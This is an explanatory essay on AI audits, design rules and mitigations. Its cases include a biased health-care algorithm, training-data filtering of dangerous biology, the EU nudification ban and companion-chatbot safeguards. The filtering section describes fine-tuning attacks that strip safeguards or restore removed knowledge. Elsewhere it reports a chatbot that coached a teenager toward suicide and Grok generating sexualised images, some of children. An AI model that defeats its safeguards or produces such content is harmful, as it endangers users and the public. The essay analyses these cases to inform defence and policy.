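The health systems wanted to help the patients who would benefit most. Predicting who would benefit is hard because it means estimating how each patient would do with and without the help. They therefore assumed that the sickest patients would benefit most, and the developer used future medical costs as a stand-in for sickness. Costs are easy to find in insurance records, but they reflect the care people receive as well as the care they need. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients' care cost $1,801 less per year on average. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest possible reasons, including barriers to getting care, discrimination and distrust of doctors.

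The algorithm did not use race as an input. Even so, any accurate prediction of cost would rank a Black patient below an equally sick white one. At the score that automatically qualified patients for the program, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. But an auditor who compared the scores only with later costs would have found almost nothing wrong. At the median score, later costs were $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients.

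To see how much the target mattered, the researchers trained three new models that differed only in what they predicted. The table describes the 3 percent of patients whom each model ranked highest.

| What the model predicted | Black patients' share of the group | The group's share of all costs | The group's share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
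| Avoidable cost, from emergencies and hospital stays | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Predicting illness instead of cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients among those the model selected, but the model then found fewer of the most expensive patients. A health system that mainly wants to save money might prefer to predict cost. An auditor can measure this trade-off, but someone else has to decide what the program is for.

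The algorithm's maker then repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. When the maker and the researchers tried a target that combined health with cost, the excess fell 84 percent, to 7,758. They tested this on existing records, and the paper reports only a plan to put the change into the product.

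In a simulation, the researchers replaced healthier white patients with sicker Black ones until the last patients admitted from each group were equally healthy, which raised the share of Black patients selected from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score* (Ragnedda and Ruiu, 2026) says a better target would have produced this increase, but no retrained model achieved it. The paper is right that an audit can certify an unequal policy if it begins after an institution has chosen the objective. Ragnedda and Ruiu want auditors to ask who chose the objective, what alternatives they considered, and what would happen without AI.

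The case is also good evidence for audits, because outsiders found the flaw. Obermeyer and colleagues had no contact with the maker until they had finished their analysis. They had unusually good data from a hospital, including the algorithm's inputs, its scores, and patients' later health and costs. By the time they found the flaw, predicting cost was the standard approach, and tools of this kind assessed roughly 200 million Americans a year, according to industry estimates.

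A developer could have checked this much earlier. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* tested a method that compared the same three targets using the records of only 1,024 patients. The choice of inputs also matters, and *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* studies it in the same health-care case. For example, if people who live far from a hospital see doctors less often, adding distance as an input would improve cost predictions, but it would also push sick people in remote areas further down the list.

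### Choosing among equally accurate models

Once a developer has chosen a target, many models may predict it equally well. Researchers call this model multiplicity. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) explains that two models with the same overall accuracy can make different predictions about particular people. One may therefore disadvantage a group much less than the other.

Suppose a vendor tests two hiring models on 100 men and 100 women, and half of each group are qualified (the figures are invented).

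| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified men selected | 45 of 50 | 42 of 50 |
| Unqualified men selected | 15 of 50 | 12 of 50 |
| Qualified women selected | 35 of 50 | 38 of 50 |
| Unqualified women selected | 5 of 50 | 8 of 50 |
| Correct decisions | 160 of 200 | 160 of 200 |
| Impact ratio for women | 40/60, or 0.67 | 46/54, or 0.85 |

Both models are right 80 percent of the time, and both select 80 qualified applicants and 20 unqualified ones. Only Model B passes the four-fifths rule, and the employer loses nothing by using it. But a vendor that looked only at accuracy might have picked Model A by chance. An auditor of the finished tool would then report a ratio of 0.67 without knowing that an equally accurate model that passes the rule had been available.

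The remedy is for the vendor to train many versions, for example with different inputs or settings, before choosing one. It discards those that are noticeably less accurate and picks the remaining version with the smallest gap. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) argues that developers can almost certainly find a less discriminatory model with some effort, although finding the least discriminatory one is difficult.

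US law already gives such models a role. Under the doctrine of disparate impact, a practice can be illegal because it disadvantages a protected group, even if nobody intended it to. *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2024) explains that a company can defend its model by showing that it serves a business purpose, but the person suing can still win by pointing to an alternative that would serve the company equally well and do less harm. Finding an alternative is hard without the company's data, but the developer could search for one fairly easily. By the end of 2024, several federal and state regulators had told companies to search for these alternatives. In April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement low priority, so the pressure to search now comes mainly from state law and private lawsuits.

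A search can also mislead the developer. With only 100 men and 100 women in the test, and about half of each selected, the measured gap between their selection rates has a standard error of about 7 percentage points. If a vendor compares 200 models on the same applicants, the one that looks fairest probably does so partly by chance. The vendor should check it on new applicants before claiming an improvement.

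The vendor also needs to know the applicants' sex or race, which privacy law may make difficult. The EU's Digital Omnibus, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), lets developers and deployers process sensitive data to find and correct bias when no other data will do. They have to protect the data and delete them once they have corrected the bias. For most systems, the provision permits them to look for bias but does not require it.

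A search of this kind would not have fixed the health-care algorithm, because the problem was its target. Every model a developer compared, however accurate, would still have predicted cost. The target has to be right before a developer looks for the fairest way to predict it.

### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

Developers of language models usually train them on a huge amount of text and then teach them to refuse dangerous requests. The dangerous knowledge remains in the weights, so anyone who has the weights can bring it back with a little more training. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested whether leaving that knowledge out from the start works better.

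The researchers filtered the training text in up to two steps. First, software searched each document for listed terms, such as "pathogen", and kept the roughly 92 percent of documents that contained fewer than two of them. A small AI classifier could then identify which of the remaining documents really concerned dangerous biology. In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the classifier and removed every document the search had flagged. Filtering with both steps used less than 1 percent as much computing power as training the model.

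The researchers then trained several models from scratch, with and without filtering. Each had 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. To avoid handling dangerous information, they tested the models on related but harmless biology. On a version of the test that did not show the possible answers, the filtered models did about as well as guessing. They did no worse than the unfiltered model on unrelated subjects.

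In a more important test, the researchers trained the filtered models on about 300 million tokens, or word fragments, of relevant scientific text to see whether an attacker could restore the missing knowledge. The models substantially resisted this for up to 10,000 training steps, while attackers had consistently undone earlier safeguards within several hundred. Even training on unrelated Wikipedia text quickly disabled the main safeguard used for comparison, but it didn't restore the filtered models' missing knowledge. Such resistance matters most for models with published weights, because the developer can't correct the copies that people already have.

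However, a filtered model can still use dangerous information it is given, for example through a web search. Adding another safeguard prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the relevant text. An attacker who can run a few hundred training steps can probably run many thousands. O'Brien and colleagues think good training material would be harder to get, since the harmless dataset they used and its test questions cost more than $200,000 to make.

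The method also seems to work better for removing facts than for removing behaviour. When other researchers filtered out toxic text, their models sometimes became easier to manipulate. O'Brien and colleagues suspect the difference arises because helping with a weapon requires precise knowledge that only a few documents contain, while a model can pick up rudeness almost anywhere. A developer therefore can't assume that filtering would remove prejudice or dishonesty.

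### Banning a product

Some products do more harm the better they work. A nudification app turns a photograph of a clothed person into a realistic image of that person naked, usually without their consent. An auditor could measure how realistic the images are, but more realistic images would make the app more harmful.

The EU has banned AI nudification apps as part of the Digital Omnibus. The ban took effect on December 2, 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026), and also covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material. Companies that break it face fines of up to €35 million or 7 percent of annual turnover (Kitson, 2026, *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*). Michael McNamara, who co-led the European Parliament's work on the law, said that victims previously had to seek a remedy after finding an image. "Now we are stopping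 it at source," he said.

A good argument for acting that early is that an audit can take too long to prevent harm. Euronews (2026) reports that in January 2026 Elon Musk's chatbot Grok was producing about 6,700 sexualised images an hour, dozens of them involving children. At that rate, it would have produced more than two million in the two weeks that even a quick audit might take. X restricted the feature after a public backlash, but that could not undo the harm to people whose images had already spread.

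The regulation bans companies from putting a system on the market if the system's intended purpose is to make the banned material. A general image generator is illegal only if its "design, training, architecture, capabilities or user-facing functionalities" make the material a foreseeable and reproducible result, without significant technical modification, and it lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. An organisation or professional that uses any system to make such material on purpose also breaks the law, however good the system's safeguards are. The AI Act's duties for users don't cover purely personal use, so action against private individuals depends on other laws, such as criminal law.

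For a dedicated nudification app, a regulator may need little more than the company's advertising as evidence. For a general image generator, someone has to test whether users can produce the prohibited material and how well the safeguards prevent it, so the ban creates work for evaluators instead of replacing them. Testing is legally awkward when producing the output is itself a crime, so the regulation states that its ban on child sexual abuse material should not prevent legitimate safety testing where national law allows it.

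While legislators were drafting the ban, AlgorithmWatch's *Perspectives on Article 5 AI Omnibus* (2026) warned that the ban could make open-source developers liable for other people's misuse even if they had taken sensible precautions. The final text partly addresses this. Regulators must consider how a developer released its system when they judge what corrections are reasonable, and a result that requires significant modification of the system doesn't count against the developer. Someone who retrains a published model to remove its safeguards has probably made such a modification, but "significant" is open to interpretation. The Commission is consulting on draft guidelines until January 8, 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026).

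The UK has chosen criminal law. The Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026) is guidance for police on new offences that cover these tools. Both approaches are too recent for anyone to know how many of the apps will disappear and how many will move to places that European authorities can't reach.

### Rules that age, and models with many purposes

A common objection to design rules is that they can lock in today's methods. In the filtering research, for example, O'Brien and colleagues expected that teaching a model false facts about dangerous biology would protect it better than filtering alone, partly because an earlier Anthropic experiment had succeeded in changing a model's beliefs. The false facts gave no better protection, and they often raised the filtered models' scores on the biology test. If a legislature had required the method after Anthropic's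 experiment, developers might have had to keep using it long after researchers found the problem.

The EU tried to avoid this in its nudification ban. The regulation lists filtering the training data, refusal training and several other possible safeguards, but doesn't require any particular one. The standard for safeguards is the current state of the art, so it can rise as methods improve. The regulation also leaves developers free to build the technical ability to generate images. The drawback is that a small company can't easily tell whether its safeguards are good enough until regulators or courts decide.

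Design rules are harder to write for general-purpose models. Obermeyer and colleagues could show that cost was the wrong target because they could compare it with the program's purpose. A chatbot may help one person write a poem and another sort job applications, so there is no single target to correct. A search for a less discriminatory model also has to be tied to a particular decision, because a version that ranks nurses more fairly may rank lorry drivers less fairly.

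Filtering and the nudification ban partly avoid this difficulty, because they concern knowledge or images that are dangerous in nearly any setting. Few subjects are so clear-cut, and much of the biology that could help someone make a weapon also helps people develop vaccines. O'Brien and colleagues did not try to decide where the boundary should be. They suggest a company could train a model without such knowledge and give trusted users access to a separate database of it. This would work only for models the company runs on its own servers.

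Some design choices are made after a general-purpose model has been trained. A vendor that turns the model into a hiring tool decides what counts as a good applicant and what information the model sees. A rule about how to define a good applicant can apply to that vendor, though it would have little relevance to the company that trained the original model.

### Auditing during development

Audits can start while these choices are still open. Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020), most of them then at Google, proposed a way to do this in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*. A company's own auditors, who are separate from the engineering team, follow a product through five stages:

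1. **Scoping.** They compare the product's purpose and likely effects with the company's principles.
2. **Mapping.** They work out who is building the product and whom it will affect, and interview some of them.
3. **Collecting documents.** They gather records of the training data and of each model's intended use and performance.
4. **Testing.** They look for failures and rank them by likelihood and severity.
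5. **Reflection.** They compare the results with what the company expected, and agree a plan for fixing problems.

At the first stage, an auditor of the health-care algorithm could have asked why a program for sick patients was going to predict spending. Changing the target then would have required little more than using another column of data. The team could also have decided that a simple count of each patient's chronic conditions was enough and that AI was unnecessary.

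This kind of audit has the usual weaknesses of self-assessment, since the auditors work for the company and judge it by its own principles. *Can AI be Auditable?* adds that outsiders rarely see the results of internal audits and don't regard them as credible. The auditors' access is still valuable because they can ask about a decision before the company has spent millions of dollars on it.

A company can also design a system so that outsiders can audit it later. *Can AI be Auditable?* calls this property auditability and counts traceable data, documentation and access to logs as part of it. A system can be auditable without being explainable. Even if nobody can explain how a hiring model reaches its scores, an auditor can check them for bias if the vendor has kept every application, its score and the version of the model that produced the score. If the vendor deletes the rejected applications,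 an auditor can't recover them. The chapter reports that developers often regard documentation as slow and optional, partly because they work on several projects at once. The EU AI Act will require documentation and logs for high-risk systems, which should help.

Without such records or an audit, outsiders mostly have to trust a company's account of its design choices. A vendor that says it searched for a less discriminatory model may have compared two versions or 500. In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues found that several leading AI developers had publicly mentioned filtering harmful material from their training data, but none had explained precisely what they removed, how they removed it, or how they checked the result.

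Asking a model questions may not show whether it has knowledge of a virus, since a model that never learned about the virus can respond much like one that did but refuses to answer. Further training can distinguish the two, because a model with hidden knowledge tends to recover it quickly, while one without it has to learn the subject almost from the beginning. O'Brien and colleagues ran this test on their small models in about 17 hours with two high-end chips. Testing a frontier model would take much more computing power, and an auditor would first need the developer's permission to train it.

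## How can audits, mitigations and design rules be combined?

Audits, mitigations and design rules all miss some harms, so how much it helps to combine them depends on whether they miss the same ones. If two safeguards each miss 20 percent of harms (an invented figure) and their misses are independent, 4 percent of harms get past both (0.2 × 0.2).

Now suppose that both safeguards are blind to the same 10 percent of cases. Each still misses 20 percent overall, so in the other 90 percent of cases each misses one in nine. Together they miss

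0.10 + 0.90 × (1/9)² ≈ 0.11,

or about 11 percent. Anyone who measured the safeguards separately would see no difference between the two situations.

A third safeguard with the same blind spot would lower the share of harms missed only from 11.1 to 10.1 percent. A different kind of safeguard that catches half of all harms, including half of those in the blind spot, would lower it to 5.6 percent. So a second good audit of the same kind may prevent fewer additional harms than a mediocre safeguard of a different kind.

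Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, compare audits of three layers: the model, the systems around it (such as monitoring and access controls) and the company's governance. They judge that model audits give the most direct evidence of dangerous abilities but cost the most and go out of date fastest, while governance audits are cheap and last longer. They consider a combination the most resilient, because one layer can detect or compensate for a weakness in another, but they did not measure this.

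### A companion chatbot used by teenagers

Companion chatbots need several kinds of safeguard. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (SB 243, 2025) defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that gives human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over many conversations. The definition excludes customer-service bots and ordinary voice assistants.

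In a 2025 statement supporting a bill, Common Sense Media, which campaigns for children's safety online, said that three in four teenagers use AI companions. The figure doesn't separate teenagers who tried a chatbot once from those who talk to one every night. Even so, rare failures could affect many children. Education Week's *New California Laws Aim to Protect Kids From Social Media* (2026) describes the case of Adam Raine, who died by suicide in 2025 after a chatbot "coached" him.

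SB 243 requires every operator of a companion chatbot to have a protocol for preventing content that encourages suicide or self-harm. The protocol must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service, and the operator must publish details of the protocol. If a reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human, the operator must make clear that it is not. When the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must also use reasonable measures against sexual images and remind the user at least every three hours to take a break.

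An earlier version of SB 243 also required regular third-party audits and a published summary of the findings, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Legislators removed this requirement before enactment, as they did with the audit requirement in SB 53. In September 2026, Governor Newsom signed further child-safety bills that include limits on chatbot sessions (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*).

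### Matching measures to harms

*A Conceptual Model to Guide AI Risk Governance Strategies* recommends choosing measures that together prevent actual harm, instead of measures that each reduce one hazard. The table applies this to the chatbot. The first two columns show one reasonable allocation, and the third describes SB 243 as enacted in 2025.

| Harm | Main measure | SB 243 | What an auditor should check |
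|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual images | Design rule: no image generator in the version for minors | Reasonable measures, for known minors | Whether a minor's account can reach the generator |
| Encouragement of self-harm | Mitigation: detect distress and offer crisis help | A published protocol | How many realistic conversations the system misses |
| Dependence on the chatbot | Design rule: no messages that pressure users to stay. Mitigation: session limits | A reminder every three hours, for known minors | How long minors spend, and what happens when they try to leave |
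| Mistaking it for a person | Mitigation: a clear notice | A clear notice | Whether the notice appears in every version |
| Treating a child as an adult | Mitigation: an age check | No age check | How often test accounts posing as children get the adult version |
| Harms nobody foresaw | Incident reporting | Yearly figures on crisis referrals | Whether complaints reach someone who can act |
| Injury despite the precautions | Liability | A right to sue | Whether the operator keeps the relevant records |

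A design rule works best against a feature that children don't need. If the minors' version has no connection to an image generator, no request will make it produce an image. An auditor can confirm that the connection is missing by inspecting the software, whereas testing a filter on a working generator might take thousands of attempts.

California's legislature tried to apply a design rule to the whole product. According to the California Assembly's *Governor's Veto AB 1064* (2025), the bill would have prohibited offering children a companion chatbot that was foreseeably capable of certain harms, such as encouraging self-harm or engaging in sexually explicit interactions. Governor Newsom vetoed it. An operator would have struggled to prove that its chatbot met this standard, because even a chatbot that passes 3,000 tests could still fail in one of every 1,000 conversations. Depending on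 how courts read "foreseeably", the bill could have kept these chatbots away from children altogether. That would be defensible, and Common Sense Media, which sponsored the bill, considers the products unsafe for anyone under 18. But legislators who want that outcome should probably ban the product for children explicitly.

Self-harm is harder to handle with a fixed rule because the right response depends on what the child has written. A ban on the word "suicide" would stop a student from discussing *Romeo and Juliet* and would miss a child who expresses despair in other words. The operator therefore needs software that detects distress and has to decide what happens after an alert.

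Suppose users have a million conversations a day and 1,000 of them involve suicidal thoughts (again, invented figures). A detector that catches 90 percent of these and wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest will produce 900 correct alerts and 9,990 false ones. Showing a crisis line's number in all 10,890 conversations does little harm. Alerting the users' parents each time could do much more, since about 92 percent of the alerts would be false and some children might stop confiding in anyone.

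Trained staff could review each alert before the operator contacts a parent. If they confirm 90 percent of the correct alerts and 5 percent of the false ones, parents receive 810 correct alerts and about 500 false ones. But the number of missed cases rises from 100 to 190. A second safeguard reduces misses only if either one is enough to trigger a response, and it adds misses if both are required. The operator should therefore show the crisis line's number immediately and have staff review alerts only before contacting a parent, which is more intrusive.

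SB 243 leaves two gaps in this scheme. A teenager who talks to a chatbot for two hours and fifty minutes every night spends nearly 20 hours a week with it and might never see a reminder to take a break. The reminder also applies only to users the operator knows are minors, which gives operators a reason not to find out users' ages. The California Assembly's *Assembly Third Reading AB 2023* (2026) describes a bill that sensibly addresses the second gap by requiring operators to check users' ages or give every user the specified protections. Operators would also have to document the risks to children from the chatbot's design, configuration and operation by July 2027.

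### Auditing the other safeguards

In this arrangement, the auditor mainly checks whether the other measures exist and work. The California Legislature's *SB 1119*, another bill on children and chatbots, comes close to this. One version defines a "child safety audit" as an independent third party's assessment of the controls, processes and systems an operator needs to comply. According to the California Assembly (2026), the bill combined the audit with age checks, prohibitions and notices to parents.

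Auditors may check only whether the controls exist, as they mostly did with systemic risks in the European platform audits. But an operator can have an excellent written protocol and a detector that doesn't work on long conversations. Auditors should therefore plant realistic test cases, written with the help of clinicians and teenagers, and report the results separately for each kind of conversation.

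For example, an auditor might run 100 short conversations that state the problem plainly, 100 that develop over several weeks, and 100 in slang or a second language. If the detector misses 2, 30 and 40 respectively, it catches 76 percent overall. An operator that tested only the first kind could truthfully advertise a 98 percent detection rate. Even if the detector caught all 300, its miss rate could still be as high as about 1 percent by the rule of three, or up to 100 missed conversations if 10,000 users a year are in distress.

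Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major AI models appear roughly every 110 days. If an operator switched to each new model as it came out, a yearly audit would examine only about one version in three. The operator could rerun the planted conversations whenever it changes the model. The auditor could return less often to check the results and write new conversations, since the developer may tune the chatbot to the old ones.

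In September 2026 the Center for Democracy and Technology set out eight factors it considers necessary for effective third-party assessment. It warned that assessments can miss the most serious risks. This warning applies to companion chatbots, where the danger probably lies in the long relationship as well as in any single answer. *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) reports the center's concern that industry proposals mostly target catastrophic risk. If a chatbot harmed teenagers one at a time, the harm would fall outside the Illinois definition of a catastrophe, however many teenagers were harmed in total.

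An operator might also use a clean audit to reassure parents while children continue to get past its age check. Publishing the miss rates, rather than only a pass, would make this harder. Somebody also has to act on those rates. Bogen, who once led responsible-AI strategy at Meta, says outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". For the chatbot, those tools would include a duty to fix what the auditor finds.

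### Incidents, lawsuits and insurance

An incident report can show which safeguard failed. If a child comes to harm after talking to a chatbot, an investigator can ask whether the operator knew the user's age, whether the detector raised an alert and whether the crisis message appeared. If the detector never raised an alert in five such cases, the auditor would know to test it next.

From July 2027, SB 243 will require operators to send California's Office of Suicide Prevention a yearly report on their protocols and number of crisis referrals, and the office will publish data from these reports. The number of referrals is a poor measure of safety. Suppose two operators each report 900 referrals, but 1,000 of the first operator's conversations called for one and 10,000 of the second's did. The first operator missed 100 conversations and the second missed 9,100. The law requires operators to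 use evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal thoughts, but it restricts the report to the items it lists, which don't include an estimate of missed cases.

The report also omits cases the detector misses, because the operator makes no referral if the software doesn't recognise a child's distress. Regulators therefore need reports from people who might notice what the operator missed, such as parents, doctors, teachers and the children themselves. Those reports will also be incomplete. If one family in ten reports a serious incident, five reports could represent 50 incidents.

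Whoever receives the reports also needs the expertise to understand them. *Solving The RAISE Act Like a (fictional) New York Detective* criticizes New York's frontier AI law for sending incident reports to an office in the state's financial regulator that, it says, lacks this expertise. For a companion chatbot, the office would need people who understand both adolescent mental health and the software.

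Lawsuits can uncover evidence that an auditor might never have thought to ask for. In an American civil case, the injured person's lawyers can demand internal documents, which may reveal that managers rejected a safer design or ignored a warning. SB 243 lets a person injured by a violation recover their actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, plus legal fees. If a court treated 50 missed break reminders as separate violations, an injured teenager could claim $50,000, but would still have to show that the violations caused the injury.

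According to the Governor of California (2025), a related state law, AB 316, prevents those who develop, alter or use AI from escaping liability by claiming that the technology acted autonomously. The operator can still dispute whether the chatbot caused the harm, and causation may be very difficult to prove when a child had other troubles. Cases also take years, and a confidential settlement may keep the evidence from the public.

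Liability also affects the people who look for faults. NTIA, the US agency that advises the president on telecommunications and information policy, suggested in 2024 that independent evaluation may depend on exposing some people to liability and protecting others. An auditor who certifies a chatbot without testing it should perhaps be liable to a family it harms, while a researcher who tests the chatbot by opening an account posing as a 14-year-old may need protection from a lawsuit for breaking the operator's terms of service.

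Insurance could give chatbot operators a financial reason to improve safety before they are sued. Suppose an insurer estimates that an operator has a 2 percent chance each year of facing a $10 million claim, for an expected annual cost of $200,000. If a credible audit and working safeguards lowered the chance to 1 percent, the insurer could reduce the annual premium by up to $100,000, which might cover much of the audit's cost. An insurer that covers many operators could also notice when products that passed the same audit keep leading to similar claims.

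This works only for harms that lead to claims. Few families will sue because a teenager has become lonelier, so an insurer has little reason to ask about it. New products also have little claims history to base a premium on, so an insurer may refuse to cover chatbots. An injured family would then have to rely on whatever money the operator has.

### What the combination costs

Overlapping laws can make operators repeat the same work. Complying with SB 243, for example, doesn't excuse an operator from duties under other laws. One operator might have to describe the same distress detector in a public protocol, a risk assessment and an audit file. Regulators could let it use one set of test results for all three, but any error in those results would then appear in all three. A good compromise would be to reuse routine records in all three documents and have the auditor collect its own test results.

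Audits cost small firms the most relative to their size. If an audit costs $100,000, an operator with 10 million users pays one cent per user, while one with 10,000 users pays $10. The Center for Democracy and Technology warns of "regulatory moats", rules that protect established companies because new competitors can't afford to comply. But a small company's chatbot can harm a child just as much as a large company's, so exempting small firms from every duty would be a poor solution.

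Many small companies also build on a model that they can't inspect. The European think tank interface notes that carmakers can demand extensive certification from their suppliers, while small firms must usually accept a large AI developer's terms. It argues that independent assessment would cost the largest developers very little compared with what they spend on training. An audit of the underlying model would spare each small operator some of the testing, but the operator would still have to test its own age check and crisis messages.

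Design rules are often cheaper for a small firm than audits, since leaving out an image generator costs almost nothing. A state could apply the design rules to every operator, provide a free set of test conversations, and require full audits only from operators with many young users. It could require the smallest operators to disclose any third-party assurance or say that they had none, a suggestion PwC made for AI companies generally and which NTIA's *Facilitate internal and independent evaluations* quotes. PwC sells assurance, but disclosure would at least let parents tell an audited chatbot from an unaudited one.

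Having several safeguards can also make each organisation less careful. The model's developer may expect the operator to catch dangerous answers, the operator may rely on how the developer trained the model, and both may rely on the auditor. If the operator has two independent safeguards that each miss 20 percent of harms, and neglects one until it misses 50 percent, the share of harms missed by both rises from 4 to 10 percent. After an injury, AB 316 prevents the companies from blaming the AI's autonomy, but they can still blame each other.

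Assigning each task to a named person or organisation should help. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* proposes a table showing how responsible each group, from company leaders to affected communities, is at each stage of a system's life. Assessors then interview the people involved to check whether they met those responsibilities. The researchers tried the method on a company's document-tagging tool and a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance, and interviewed six experts about it. They found early signs that the method was usable and could identify problems specific to a system, but they have not shown that it prevents harm. For the chatbot, the table should at least name who responds to a distress alert overnight.

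The last drawback is that a long list of measures can lead people to do none of them well. Five independent safeguards that each miss 60 percent of harms would together miss about 8 percent (0.6⁵), twice the 4 percent missed by two independent safeguards that each miss 20 percent. Weak safeguards are also likely to miss the same harms, for example if the same overworked team runs all of them using the same faulty age data. The five could then together miss much more than 8 percent.

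An operator can record which safeguard catches each planted conversation and use the results to decide where to focus its effort. A measure that takes little effort is worth keeping if it catches cases the others miss, even if its overall score is poor. If the three-hour reminder has no effect once session limits are in place, the legislature could drop it and let the operator work on its distress detector instead.
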